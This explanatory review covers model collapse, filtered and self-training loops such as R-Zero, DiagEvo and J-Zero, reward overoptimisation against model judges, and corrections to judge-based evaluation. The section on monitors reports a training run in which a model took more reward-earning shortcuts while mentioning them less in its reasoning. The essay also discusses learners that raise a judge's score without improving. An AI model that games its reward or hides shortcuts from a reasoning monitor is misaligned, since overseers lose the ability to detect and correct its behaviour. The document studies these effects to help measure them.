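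The proof uses a simple generator, a bell curve. Each round fits a new curve's average and variance to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, then discards the samples. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original data grows without bound. The variance can shrink slowly. With 1,000 samples per round, it typically takes about 700 rounds to halve.

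The researchers also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also more passages that the original model would never have produced. Their perplexity, a measure of error in predicting real text, got worse. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

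### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They analysed a linear model with $d$ unknown numbers, trained on $T$ new examples per round with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected error of the $n$th model is

$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

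When each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the $i$th batch makes up $1/i$ of the training set on arrival, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's squared error. By the tenth model, the squared error is 1.55 times the first model's if data accumulates, and ten times if each batch replaces the last.

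Experiments mostly agreed. Small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, got worse when newly generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or improved when the new stories were added to it. The larger amount of data only partly explained the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. When data accumulated, models of molecules also held steady, but models of faces had slowly rising error and stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in TinyStories, so that experiment tests whether repeated retraining preserves the starting data, regardless of its source.

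Even when the error stays bounded, it can be larger than it would have been without the generated data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* finds the same limit of 1.64 on error growth when the task is to estimate an average and all data after the first round is generated. A learner that ignored everything after the first round would do better, because its error would not grow (a factor of 1). *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In these simple settings, unfiltered generated data adds no information, and keeping the old data only limits the harm.

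*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data across training rounds can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but the proof requires that the statistical model meet standard conditions and that the number of samples grow slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs models that violate those conditions and collapse arbitrarily fast. In a network of models that learn from one another, the source of the data matters more than whether a model wrote it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on generated data can remain stable if its generator learns only from stable sources.

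### A dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers count any rise in error as collapse, some count only a rise without limit, and others count the loss of rare data or the appearance of false data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on accumulating data and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

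The OPT-125m result is open to the same dispute. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic experiments. Existing online text remains available after a model is trained, and leading laboratories already hold large stores of human text. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of rounds of retraining before all variety disappears grows with the size of the dataset, so developers with web-scale data could train trillions of models before noticing a loss of variety. The researchers predict no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect rare data to be lost at an unknown rate.

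Two of the paper's four researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so its conclusion is not fully independent, but the distinction they draw is sound. Xie and Hu (2026) still describe collapse in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* as generally irreversible, and as inevitable when models train only on generated data. Their description applies, at most, to loops with no filter and no stable source of data.

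The reassurance is weaker for small loops. Schaeffer and colleagues were discussing pre-training on web-scale data, but the repair company fine-tunes on 1,000 new answers each round, which is close to replacement. Its advice on lead pipes has about an even chance of disappearing within two rounds, though total collapse might take thousands.

### How a filter changes the loop

The company does not keep everything its model writes, however, because its judge rejects some answers. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when such a filter is itself partly wrong. Their learner estimates a list of $p$ numbers, $\theta^\star$, from examples of the form

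$$y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the answer and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first estimate comes from real examples. After that, the current model generates answers, the filter accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on those accepted. The filter accepts an example if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

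Here $\theta_c$ is the filter's centre, the value of $\theta$ that it treats as most plausible. The radius $r$ sets how far an answer may deviate, so a smaller $r$ means a stricter filter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The filter's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the truth. The filter only accepts or rejects answers, and nobody has to know its centre, so a person who can tell a plausible answer from an implausible one could serve as the filter.

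After one round, the expected squared error has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^1-\theta^\star\rVert^2 = V_{\text{new}} + V_{\text{old}} + B^2$$

$V_{\text{new}}$ is noise from the generated sample, which shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows. $V_{\text{old}}$ is what remains of the first estimate's random error. The filter reduces this part by rejecting answers that conflict with the information built into it. $B$ is the bias that the filter adds. Retraining helps if the fall in random error outweighs the new noise and the added bias.

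### An example with one number

Suppose the right pressure for a pump is 2.0 bar. The generator's answers average 1.9 bar, with a standard deviation of 1 bar. The filter accepts any answer within 2.1 bar of 2.2 bar, so from 0.1 to 4.3 bar.

This filter rejects fewer than 5% of the answers, but it rejects more low answers than high ones because 1.9 is closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. The accepted answers average about 1.96, and a learner trained on enough of them shifts to that average. Each later round also moves the learner about a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.2.

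| Round | Estimate (bar) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.960 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 2.008 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.046 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 2.102 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 2.168 | 0.168 |
| Long run | 2.200 | 0.200 |

The estimate improves until it passes 2.0 and then gets worse, and by round five it is less accurate than at the start. The share of answers that pass the filter would rise slightly throughout, so the company could not detect the turning point from the filter's verdicts and would need some independent measurements of pumps.

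Whether such a filter helps depends on how good the first estimate is, so the same filter can help a company with little data and harm one with more. If the first estimate is the average of $N$ real measurements with the same scatter, its expected squared error is $1/N$. One round with plenty of generated data changes this to about $0.64/N + 0.0016$, and in the long run it becomes $0.04$, the square of the filter's bias. With fewer than 25 measurements, even the long-run error is lower than the initial error. Between 25 and 225, the first round reduces the error, but further rounds eventually raise it above its initial value. With more than 225, even the first round increases the error.

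The general theorem by Yi and colleagues covers any number of dimensions. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate after round $k$ and the filter's centre. For some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples per dimension in round $j$. The first term is the remaining distance from the filter's centre, which shrinks every round. The pump example has $\rho \approx 0.8$. The second term is accumulated sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The learner then converges to $\theta_c$, wherever it started and wherever the truth lies.

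A stricter filter brings the estimate to the same final value faster. If the pump filter accepted only answers within 1.4 of its centre, each round would close about half the gap between the estimate and that centre, and the estimate would pass the truth in the first round. Unlimited data in a single round would not close the whole gap, because it removes only the noise. Without a filter, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction, so more data can stop it from drifting but cannot improve it.

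If the number of accepted examples stays fixed, the noise term remains bounded, so a filtered loop can avoid runaway error even if it discards the old data every round. The learner ends up at or near the truth unless the filter is biased, in which case the learner still avoids runaway error but acquires the filter's mistakes.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first checked the theorem by simulation. With a biased filter, the learner settled at the filter's centre over 60 rounds, and it settled sooner when the filter was stricter.

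In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In each of 40 rounds, a second network scored the generated images for realism, and the generator retrained on the best 10% for each digit. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. With the strongest filter, the generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56.

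The strongest filter had been trained on all 60,000 images, so the loop reached that quality by passing on some of what the filter had learned from the other images, not from the 500 examples alone. Filters trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or even a decline. The researchers also suspect that their filter rejected too many harder-to-generate digits. A filter can therefore raise average quality while removing rare content, which is the same loss that occurs in early collapse.

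For text, they used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset. After initial training on an eighth of the data, the model wrote summaries for the training articles. The filter kept the eighth of these that shared the most words with the human-written summaries, and the model trained on the kept summaries. Over 15 rounds, its test score rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

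The filter in this experiment compared every summary with a correct answer, which most real filters can't do. The result is evidence that good filtering helps a language model, but the experiment did not test the effect of a biased judge. The unfiltered model did not collapse either, perhaps because each summary still had to fit a real article.

The theorem assumes a single true $\theta^\star$ that a linear model can represent. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model. A judge of chat answers may also have no single centre, because its many preferences vary with the prompt. But the mechanism requires only a filter that rejects errors in one direction more often than in the other.

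### Damage that average scores can miss

Developers who watch only one average score may notice a problem late. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly retrained GPT-2, an older small language model, on its own text. Over the first two rounds, perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0, but entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 3.48 to 2.64. Perplexity then worsened to 50.1 by round four and 208 by round ten.

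Entropy is an imperfect warning sign, however. It also fell to about 2.5 in a run that limited the generated data and did not collapse. Zhang counts a halving of entropy as the warning, but GPT-2's entropy halved only in round four, when its perplexity was already well above the starting value. In five runs with TinyStories, the warning typically came two rounds before visible collapse, but Zhang counted collapse as visible only once perplexity exceeded five times its best value.

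With a small amount of real data, a TinyStories model from round two recovered to a perplexity of 63.9, while one from round eight reached only 123.9. A larger amount brought both to around 40. Zhang proposes adjusting the amount of generated data as training proceeds, but fixing it at the same average share, 27%, gave slightly better perplexity (10.94 against 11.91).

Social bias can grow in the same way. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies covering 28 professions. The model then trained for five rounds on biographies with real openings that it had completed itself, writing about half the text. The researchers scored the gap between men and women in how accurately the model named their professions. This score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to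 10.6. The retraining strengthened existing associations, such as the one between women and nursing.

The improvement in perplexity is misleading because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. General ability also fell, from 42.1% to 32.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the damage was visible by the end. Better evidence of hidden damage comes from a variant in which every round restarted from an earlier checkpoint instead of the latest model. After one round, the gap score had risen to 17.5 while the MMLU score had not changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the growing bias.

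In another version, the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples. The gap score rose to 18.8 in round two, then fell to 13.5 by round five, when the MMLU score had dropped to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The gap probably shrank because the model had become worse for everyone. All these results come from one small model, so they are a reason to measure bias separately in each round, but they don't show how fast it grows in larger models.

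A loop can also damage screening, a step before training that statisticians often use when they have thousands of possible inputs. Screening ranks the inputs by how closely each is related to the outcome and discards the lowest-ranked ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies the case where each generation's model supplies the outcome labels for the next. Screening then ranks inputs by their relation to the latest model's labels instead of to the real outcome. If it discards a relevant input, later training on the remaining inputs cannot recover information that only that input contained.

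In the simplest case, with unrelated inputs and no noise in the generated labels, each round multiplies the average signal by $m/p$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the number of possible inputs, which is larger. With half as many examples as inputs, less than 0.1% of the signal remains after ten rounds. Screening for the inputs that matter eventually becomes a random draw. If three of 4,088 inputs matter and the screen keeps 100, the chance of keeping all three is then about 1 in 70,000.

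Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. With all three screening methods, using generated labels led to a different selection of inputs than using real labels would have. Models trained on those inputs predicted less well, even when the final training used real labels.

Accumulating data is less certain to help here than in the earlier experiments. A larger sample makes the ranking more precise, but doesn't help if the combined labels put irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Using real labels for a fixed share of examples preserves part of the correct signal. With 10% real labels, the average margin between relevant and irrelevant inputs eventually settles at a tenth of its original size, which may be too small to detect with few examples.

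### When nobody knows which labels are real

Remedies that keep or favour real data are easiest to apply when developers know which data is real. *Learning from Synthetic Data* analyses the case where they don't. In every round, each new label comes from the previous model with probability $\alpha$ and from the true rule otherwise. The learner keeps all the data and trains in the ordinary way, by choosing the model that fits the most labels.

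Suppose a rare kind of valve is missing from the repair company's first dataset, and the first model gives the wrong answer about whether it is safe to open. Later datasets include the valve, with wrong labels from the model and correct ones from plumbers. Each new model learns whichever label is more common, so as long as the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones, it repeats the mistake and adds more wrong labels.

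The lead of wrong labels over right ones behaves like a random walk that goes up with probability $\alpha$, the share of labels the model supplies, and down with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is at most one half, the right labels eventually catch up. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the chance that the wrong labels take the lead at once and never lose it is $2\alpha - 1$, which is 20% for $\alpha = 0.6$ and 50% for $\alpha = 0.75$. In that case the average error no longer falls towards zero, however many rounds follow, even though every round adds some correct labels.

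Estimating an average is less fragile, but the threshold is again one half. When at most half the data is generated, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, as it does with real data. When the generated fraction $\alpha$ is above one half, the variance falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$. With 75% generated data, halving the variance takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

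The paper also shows that a different training method can succeed with any share of generated labels below 100%. If a new label disagrees with the previous model's prediction, that model cannot have produced it, so it must come from the true rule. The learner can use these disagreements to work out where the previous model is wrong. The method requires access to the previous model, knowledge of $\alpha$ and true labels without mistakes. None of these conditions is likely to hold on the open web, where many models and careless people supply the text. A company that runs its own loop can get much of the same benefit by recording which labels its plumbers wrote.

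### A loop that kept improving

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained five open models for five generations without collapse. Their method, KITE, first uses the questions a model gets wrong to estimate which skills it lacks. The model then writes new questions about those skills, with its sampling adjusted to make less likely words more common. A filter keeps questions on which the model's own plausible answers disagree moderately, because these are neither too easy nor too hard. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checks and corrects the answers.

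Llama-3-8B's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 43.5% to 45.2%. Training on the initial human data alone gave 44.6%, and Self-Instruct, an older way of generating questions, gave 43.9%. For all five models, KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The researchers ran the loop for nine generations on a smaller Llama model, which kept improving, but by less and less.

KITE's choice of questions explains the extra gain, but probably not why there was no collapse, because the simpler methods of writing questions also avoided a serious decline. All the methods shared three safeguards: they kept the human data in the training set, started each generation again from the same base model, and used gpt-5-mini to check the answers. Luo and colleagues say that keeping the verified human data rules out a catastrophic fall in accuracy.

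The choice of questions still mattered. In a preliminary test on school mathematics, ordinary generated data improved several skills Llama-3-8B already had but made weak ones, such as algebra, worse. When Luo and colleagues removed KITE's step for targeting weak skills, the average score fell to 43.2%, slightly below the untrained model's score. The skill estimates are rough because a language model assigned skills to each question and no expert checked the assignments.

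The outside labeller also adds knowledge that the learner doesn't have, so the loop is partly a form of distillation, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The result fits the theorem on filters, since a learner can gain for many rounds if the model that checks its data is much more accurate than it is. The experiment doesn't show that a model could improve in the same way by checking its own answers.

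## Training a model on its own marks or on another model's

KITE relied on a stronger outside model to check its answers. In other systems, a single language model writes the questions, answers them and decides which answers count as correct. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the next version learns it.

### A loop with no answer key

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual starting point for such systems. It uses two copies of one model. The challenger is the generator and writes mathematics questions, while the solver is the learner and tries to answer them. One round has four steps:

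1. The challenger writes a batch of questions.
2. The solver answers each question several times. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct only because the model itself produced it.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which the solver agreed with itself neither too much nor too little.
4. The solver trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new answer that matches the pseudo-label.

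The challenger trains as well. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give its reward for a question as

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{repetition penalty}$$

where $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them do, because very easy questions teach the solver little and hopeless ones give it no clear signal. But without an answer key, $p$ measures agreement and not correctness. The challenger therefore learns to write questions on which the majority answer is much less reliable than it would be on easy ones.

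Some related systems get their answers from outside the solver. Absolute Zero sets programming tasks and runs the code to find the right answers, and SPICE extracts questions and answers from documents.

### How a shared mistake wins the vote

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of finding the sum of all real solutions to $\sqrt{x+6} = x$. Squaring both sides gives $x = 3$ and $x = -2$, but $-2$ fails in the original equation, so the correct sum is 3. A solver that doesn't check the two candidates adds them and answers 1.

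Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, filters out a question unless the solver's leading answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. For example, if the solver answers a question 12 times, it might give the answer "1" seven times, "3" four times and something else once. The leading answer then has 58% of the votes and 1.75 times as many as the runner-up, so the question passes and its pseudo-label is "1".

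The solver then writes eight new answers. Each earns a reward $r_i$ of +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If five of the answers are 1, which is wrong, and three are 3, which is right, each 1 gets +0.77 and each 3 gets −1.29. Training then makes the mistake more probable and the correct reasoning less probable.

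The next vote is then even more likely to go wrong. If the solver makes this mistake 60% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, the mistake wins a 12-answer vote outright about 67% of the time. If training raises the mistake's rate to 70%, it wins about 88% of the time. Collecting more answers per vote would make a mistake this common even more likely to win.

### Pseudo-labels that get worse

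Wei and colleagues measured how often the majority answer was right on 200 new questions from the challenger in each round. A larger Qwen model proposed reference answers, which people verified and corrected. When the challenger chose its questions freely and the filter used only the 25–75% condition, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five, so the share of wrong labels roughly doubled.

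Some of this fall probably occurred because the challenger's questions became harder over the rounds. The figures also cover all 200 questions, including those the filter would have rejected, so the labels used in training may have been somewhat better or worse.

DiagEvo tries to improve the labels by changing what the challenger writes. An outside model with 4 billion parameters compares an answer that lost the vote with one that won and identifies the reasoning error behind the difference. A memory stores these errors, and the challenger writes new questions aimed at the most frequent ones. Accuracy on the round-five questions was 72% with this memory and 75% with the runner-up condition added. All the solvers answered the same 200 questions, so difficulty can't explain this 10-point improvement. The 3 points gained by adding the runner-up condition amount to only six questions, which is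 weak evidence that the condition helps the labels.

The repair depends on the vote usually being right. If most answers omitted the check of $-2$, the memory could record the check as an error. DiagEvo also treats an error as mastered once the solver's answers to related questions reach an average agreement rate of at least 70%. A solver that consistently makes the same mistake would also meet that standard. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can pass their filter.

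Test scores rose at first despite the worsening labels. The solver, Qwen3-8B, initially averaged 63.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. With both filter conditions but no memory, it peaked at 69.5% in round three and fell to 68.0% by round seven. With the memory, it peaked at 72.3% in round five and fell to 71.4% by round seven. These declines are small, and both solvers finished well above their starting point. In longer runs of a similar system, which Wei and colleagues review, performance improved and then collapsed, and filtering by consistency only delayed the collapse.

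Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to find the best round. A developer without such questions would have trouble knowing when to stop, because a solver's answers can become more consistent with each other even as they get worse.

A small amount of human data also helps. Yu, Liang and colleagues gave the challenger a few human-written examples to imitate and mixed the same examples into the solver's training. R-Zero brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 53.7 on nine benchmarks. Adding 1% of a dataset of 232,000 human examples raised this to 55.1, and 5% raised it to 56.7. A model trained on the whole dataset scored 56.0.

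### A loop whose labels improved

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports pseudo-labels that became more accurate. Its system, EasyRL, has no challenger and starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones whose answers are withheld from the model. After training on the easy problems, the model labels the hard ones. It first accepts an answer if two attempts at the problem agree. It then reconsiders its answers to moderately uncertain problems and leaves the most uncertain for later rounds. The 2,000 known answers stay in the training data throughout.

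| Model | Label accuracy on all hard problems, round 1 to round 3 | Label accuracy on problems left over from earlier rounds, round 2 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9% to 38.3% | 24.7% to 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% to 46.5% | 29.5% to 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.7% to 25.3% | 18.4% to 13.9% |

The middle column rises, whereas DiagEvo's experiment showed a fall, but the two measure different things. EasyRL tests each round's model on the same problems, while the challenger in DiagEvo keeps writing new, harder ones. The right-hand column is closer to DiagEvo's measure, and it falls steeply. By round three, about six out of seven labels on the leftover problems were wrong.

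EasyRL's design should make it more stable. Its known answers act as reference data, its problems cannot drift towards whatever confuses the solver, and it starts with labels on which the model's answers agree, whereas R-Zero's challenger looks for disagreement. Even so, EasyRL's gains soon stopped. The smallest Qwen model averaged 37.1%, 38.6% and 40.3% on five mathematics benchmarks after the first three rounds, then 40.4% and 39.5% after the next two. The researchers suspect that noise from wrong labels had accumulated.

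### Losing the answers that could correct the vote

A later vote can correct a wrong majority answer only if the model still sometimes produces the right one. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority answers to a fixed set of problems. They found that this training makes the model less likely to keep producing the right answer when the majority is wrong.

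After Qwen3-4B trained this way on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, without seeing the answers, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 67.4% to 79.3%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%. When the majority answer was wrong, Zhou and colleagues found that at least one of the other answers was right in 45.1% of cases early in training and 38.3% later. A developer who tracked only single attempts would have seen a clear improvement while the model was losing its ability to correct itself.

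Their own system, EVOL-RL, still favours the majority answer but also rewards unusual reasoning. A majority answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and a minority answer between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher when the reasoning is less like that of the other answers. EVOL-RL also changes the training objective to keep the model's choices more varied, and allows larger increases in the probability of rare, highly rewarded answers.

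With these changes, single-attempt accuracy was 79.8%, about the same as with TTRL, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose to 93.8%. When the majority was wrong, at least one minority answer was right in 55.5% of cases, up from 45.3%. EVOL-RL makes the right answer less likely to disappear before a later vote, but it does not correct wrong labels, since a right answer in the minority still receives a negative reward.

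### Training the judge as well

Majority voting suits questions with one short answer. When the task is to write a letter of complaint or give advice about a leaking boiler, hardly any two answers are identical, so the loop needs a judge. In *J-Zero* (August 2026), Chu, Jeon and colleagues train a challenger, a solver and a judge together. The judge scores the solver's answers, the solver learns to raise that score, and the challenger learns to write tasks on which the score is low.

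If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it could reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers whose order they assume from how the model produced them. In one type of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer. The judge $J$ then minimises

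$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the supposedly better answer to task $x$ and $y^-$ is the other.

To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in every pair, in both orders, and excluded ties. Claude chose the solver's answer over the challenger's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round, but in only about 66% later. The solver's lead probably shrank because the tasks had become hard for both. Claude chose combined answers over direct ones in 21.1% of pairs in the first round, in fewer than half until round four, and in roughly 70–80% after that.

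At first, therefore, most of the pairs with combined answers trained the judge to prefer the wrong answer. If both types were equally common, about 55% of the labels would have been right in the first round, little better than chance, and around 70% in the later rounds.

These early errors seem to have done little lasting harm. When Chu and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs with combined answers, the solver still outperformed one trained with a fixed judge. Alternatively, the labels may have been better than Claude's verdicts suggest. A check by one model judge can also miss a preference it shares with the judge being trained, such as a preference for answers that look thorough.

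The full J-Zero system improved in each of ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. With Qwen3-4B as solver, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. J-Zero uses no outside training examples, but its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. Some of the solver's improvement may come from knowledge already in that reward model, as with a strong filter.

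### When the judge's score and an independent grade part

Chu and colleagues also tried the common arrangement of training a solver against a separate, fixed model, in this case the original Skywork judge. The solver kept up with the full system for about three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tests with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tests. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish.

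A simple calculation shows how a learner can continue to please its judge after it has stopped improving. As before, the judge's score is $s = q + e$, the answer's quality plus the judge's error. The usual RL objective makes each answer more probable in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant). If quality and error both follow bell curves across the learner's answers, training changes their averages by

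$$\Delta\bar{q} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,\text{error})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\overline{\text{error}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,\text{error})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the quality of answers and the judge's error are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Then 80% of the rise in the judge's score is real improvement. Once nearly all the answers are good, the standard deviation of their quality might be only 0.25. If that of the judge's error is still 0.5, only 20% of any further rise is real, and an independent grader would see little change.

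Quality can even fall when the features that the judge overrates tend to make answers worse, strongly enough that the covariance outweighs the variation in quality. If the judge scores padded answers higher but the padding crowds out useful instructions, the repair company's scores could rise while its advice got worse.

The Umbrela experiment described earlier found such a gap between a judge's scores and human labels, though Umbrela reordered search results rather than training a model. By contrast, the story-ranking system also scored well with a judge that was not used in its training.

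Updating the judge may make the two grades diverge later. In J-Zero, it also improved the judge's results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models that is separate from the loop. But if a developer also used the updated judge to report progress, scores from different rounds would no longer be directly comparable.

### Training that changed what a monitor could see

Training can also make a measurement less accurate by changing the evidence used to make it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for signs of shortcuts, solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

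Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

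In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall.

The figures also show why checking a monitor once, before training, is not enough. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so a monitor that found every mention would report a 10% fall in shortcuts. Correcting for the 11.2% missed at the start would raise the final count only from 80 to 90, when the model took 126.

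## Evaluation protocols that account for the feedback

Correcting a judge's scores raises the same problem as correcting Google's monitor: training can change the error rates on which the correction relies. The standard correction comes from medical testing, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it rejects:

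$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the repair company has a plumber grade a few hundred of its answers and finds that its judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The judge accepts 62% of the learner's answers, so the true rate is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. After the learner is trained against this judge for a round, the judge accepts 76%. The same formula now gives 80%, and the company reports a gain of 20 points.

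But suppose training has cut the judge's specificity on the new answers to 0.50. The same raw score of 76% then corrects to 0.26/0.40, or 65%, so the real gain is 5 points. The raw score rose by 14 points, so correcting it with the old error rates moved the estimate further from the real gain.

No study seems to have measured how far training against a judge lowers its specificity, so the 0.50 is only an illustration. Specificity is likely to fall because the judge accepts the bad answers that fool it, and the learner then imitates them. In the extreme case, the next learner reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict. About 87% of the accepted answers in the example are good, so the learner has improved a great deal. But the judge accepts every bad answer the learner still writes, so its specificity is zero. The observed acceptance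 rate is 100%, which the old correction converts to an impossible 114%.

Lee and colleagues prove that their correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. Training a model against the judge can change those error rates, so a one-time calibration can become inaccurate even if it was perfect at the time.

### Predictions that change what they predict

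Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of this situation. Their simplest example is a bank that thinks an applicant may default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution $D(\theta)$ depend on the model $\theta$ in use. Retraining then means

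$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model brought about. If retraining returns the same model, that model is "performatively stable". A model is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself.

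The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Suppose a known feature raises the chance of heads by 20 points, and forecasting an increase raises it further, by a fifth of the forecast amount. A forecaster who starts at 20 points sees an increase of 24, forecasts 24, sees 24.8, and eventually settles at 25, where the forecast is stable. A forecast of 33 points has the lowest squared error, even though the actual increase would then be only about 27, because the exaggerated forecast makes heads more certain and therefore easier to predict.

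Perdomo and colleagues' framework fits language-model judges, although their paper does not discuss them. The choice of judge affects how a model is trained, and therefore which answers the judge will later grade. Recalibrating or updating the judge after every round is a form of retraining. The paper proves that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Otherwise retraining can fail to converge, and in one example the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Language models do not meet the paper's conditions, so a developer cannot assume that repeated updates to the judge will converge.

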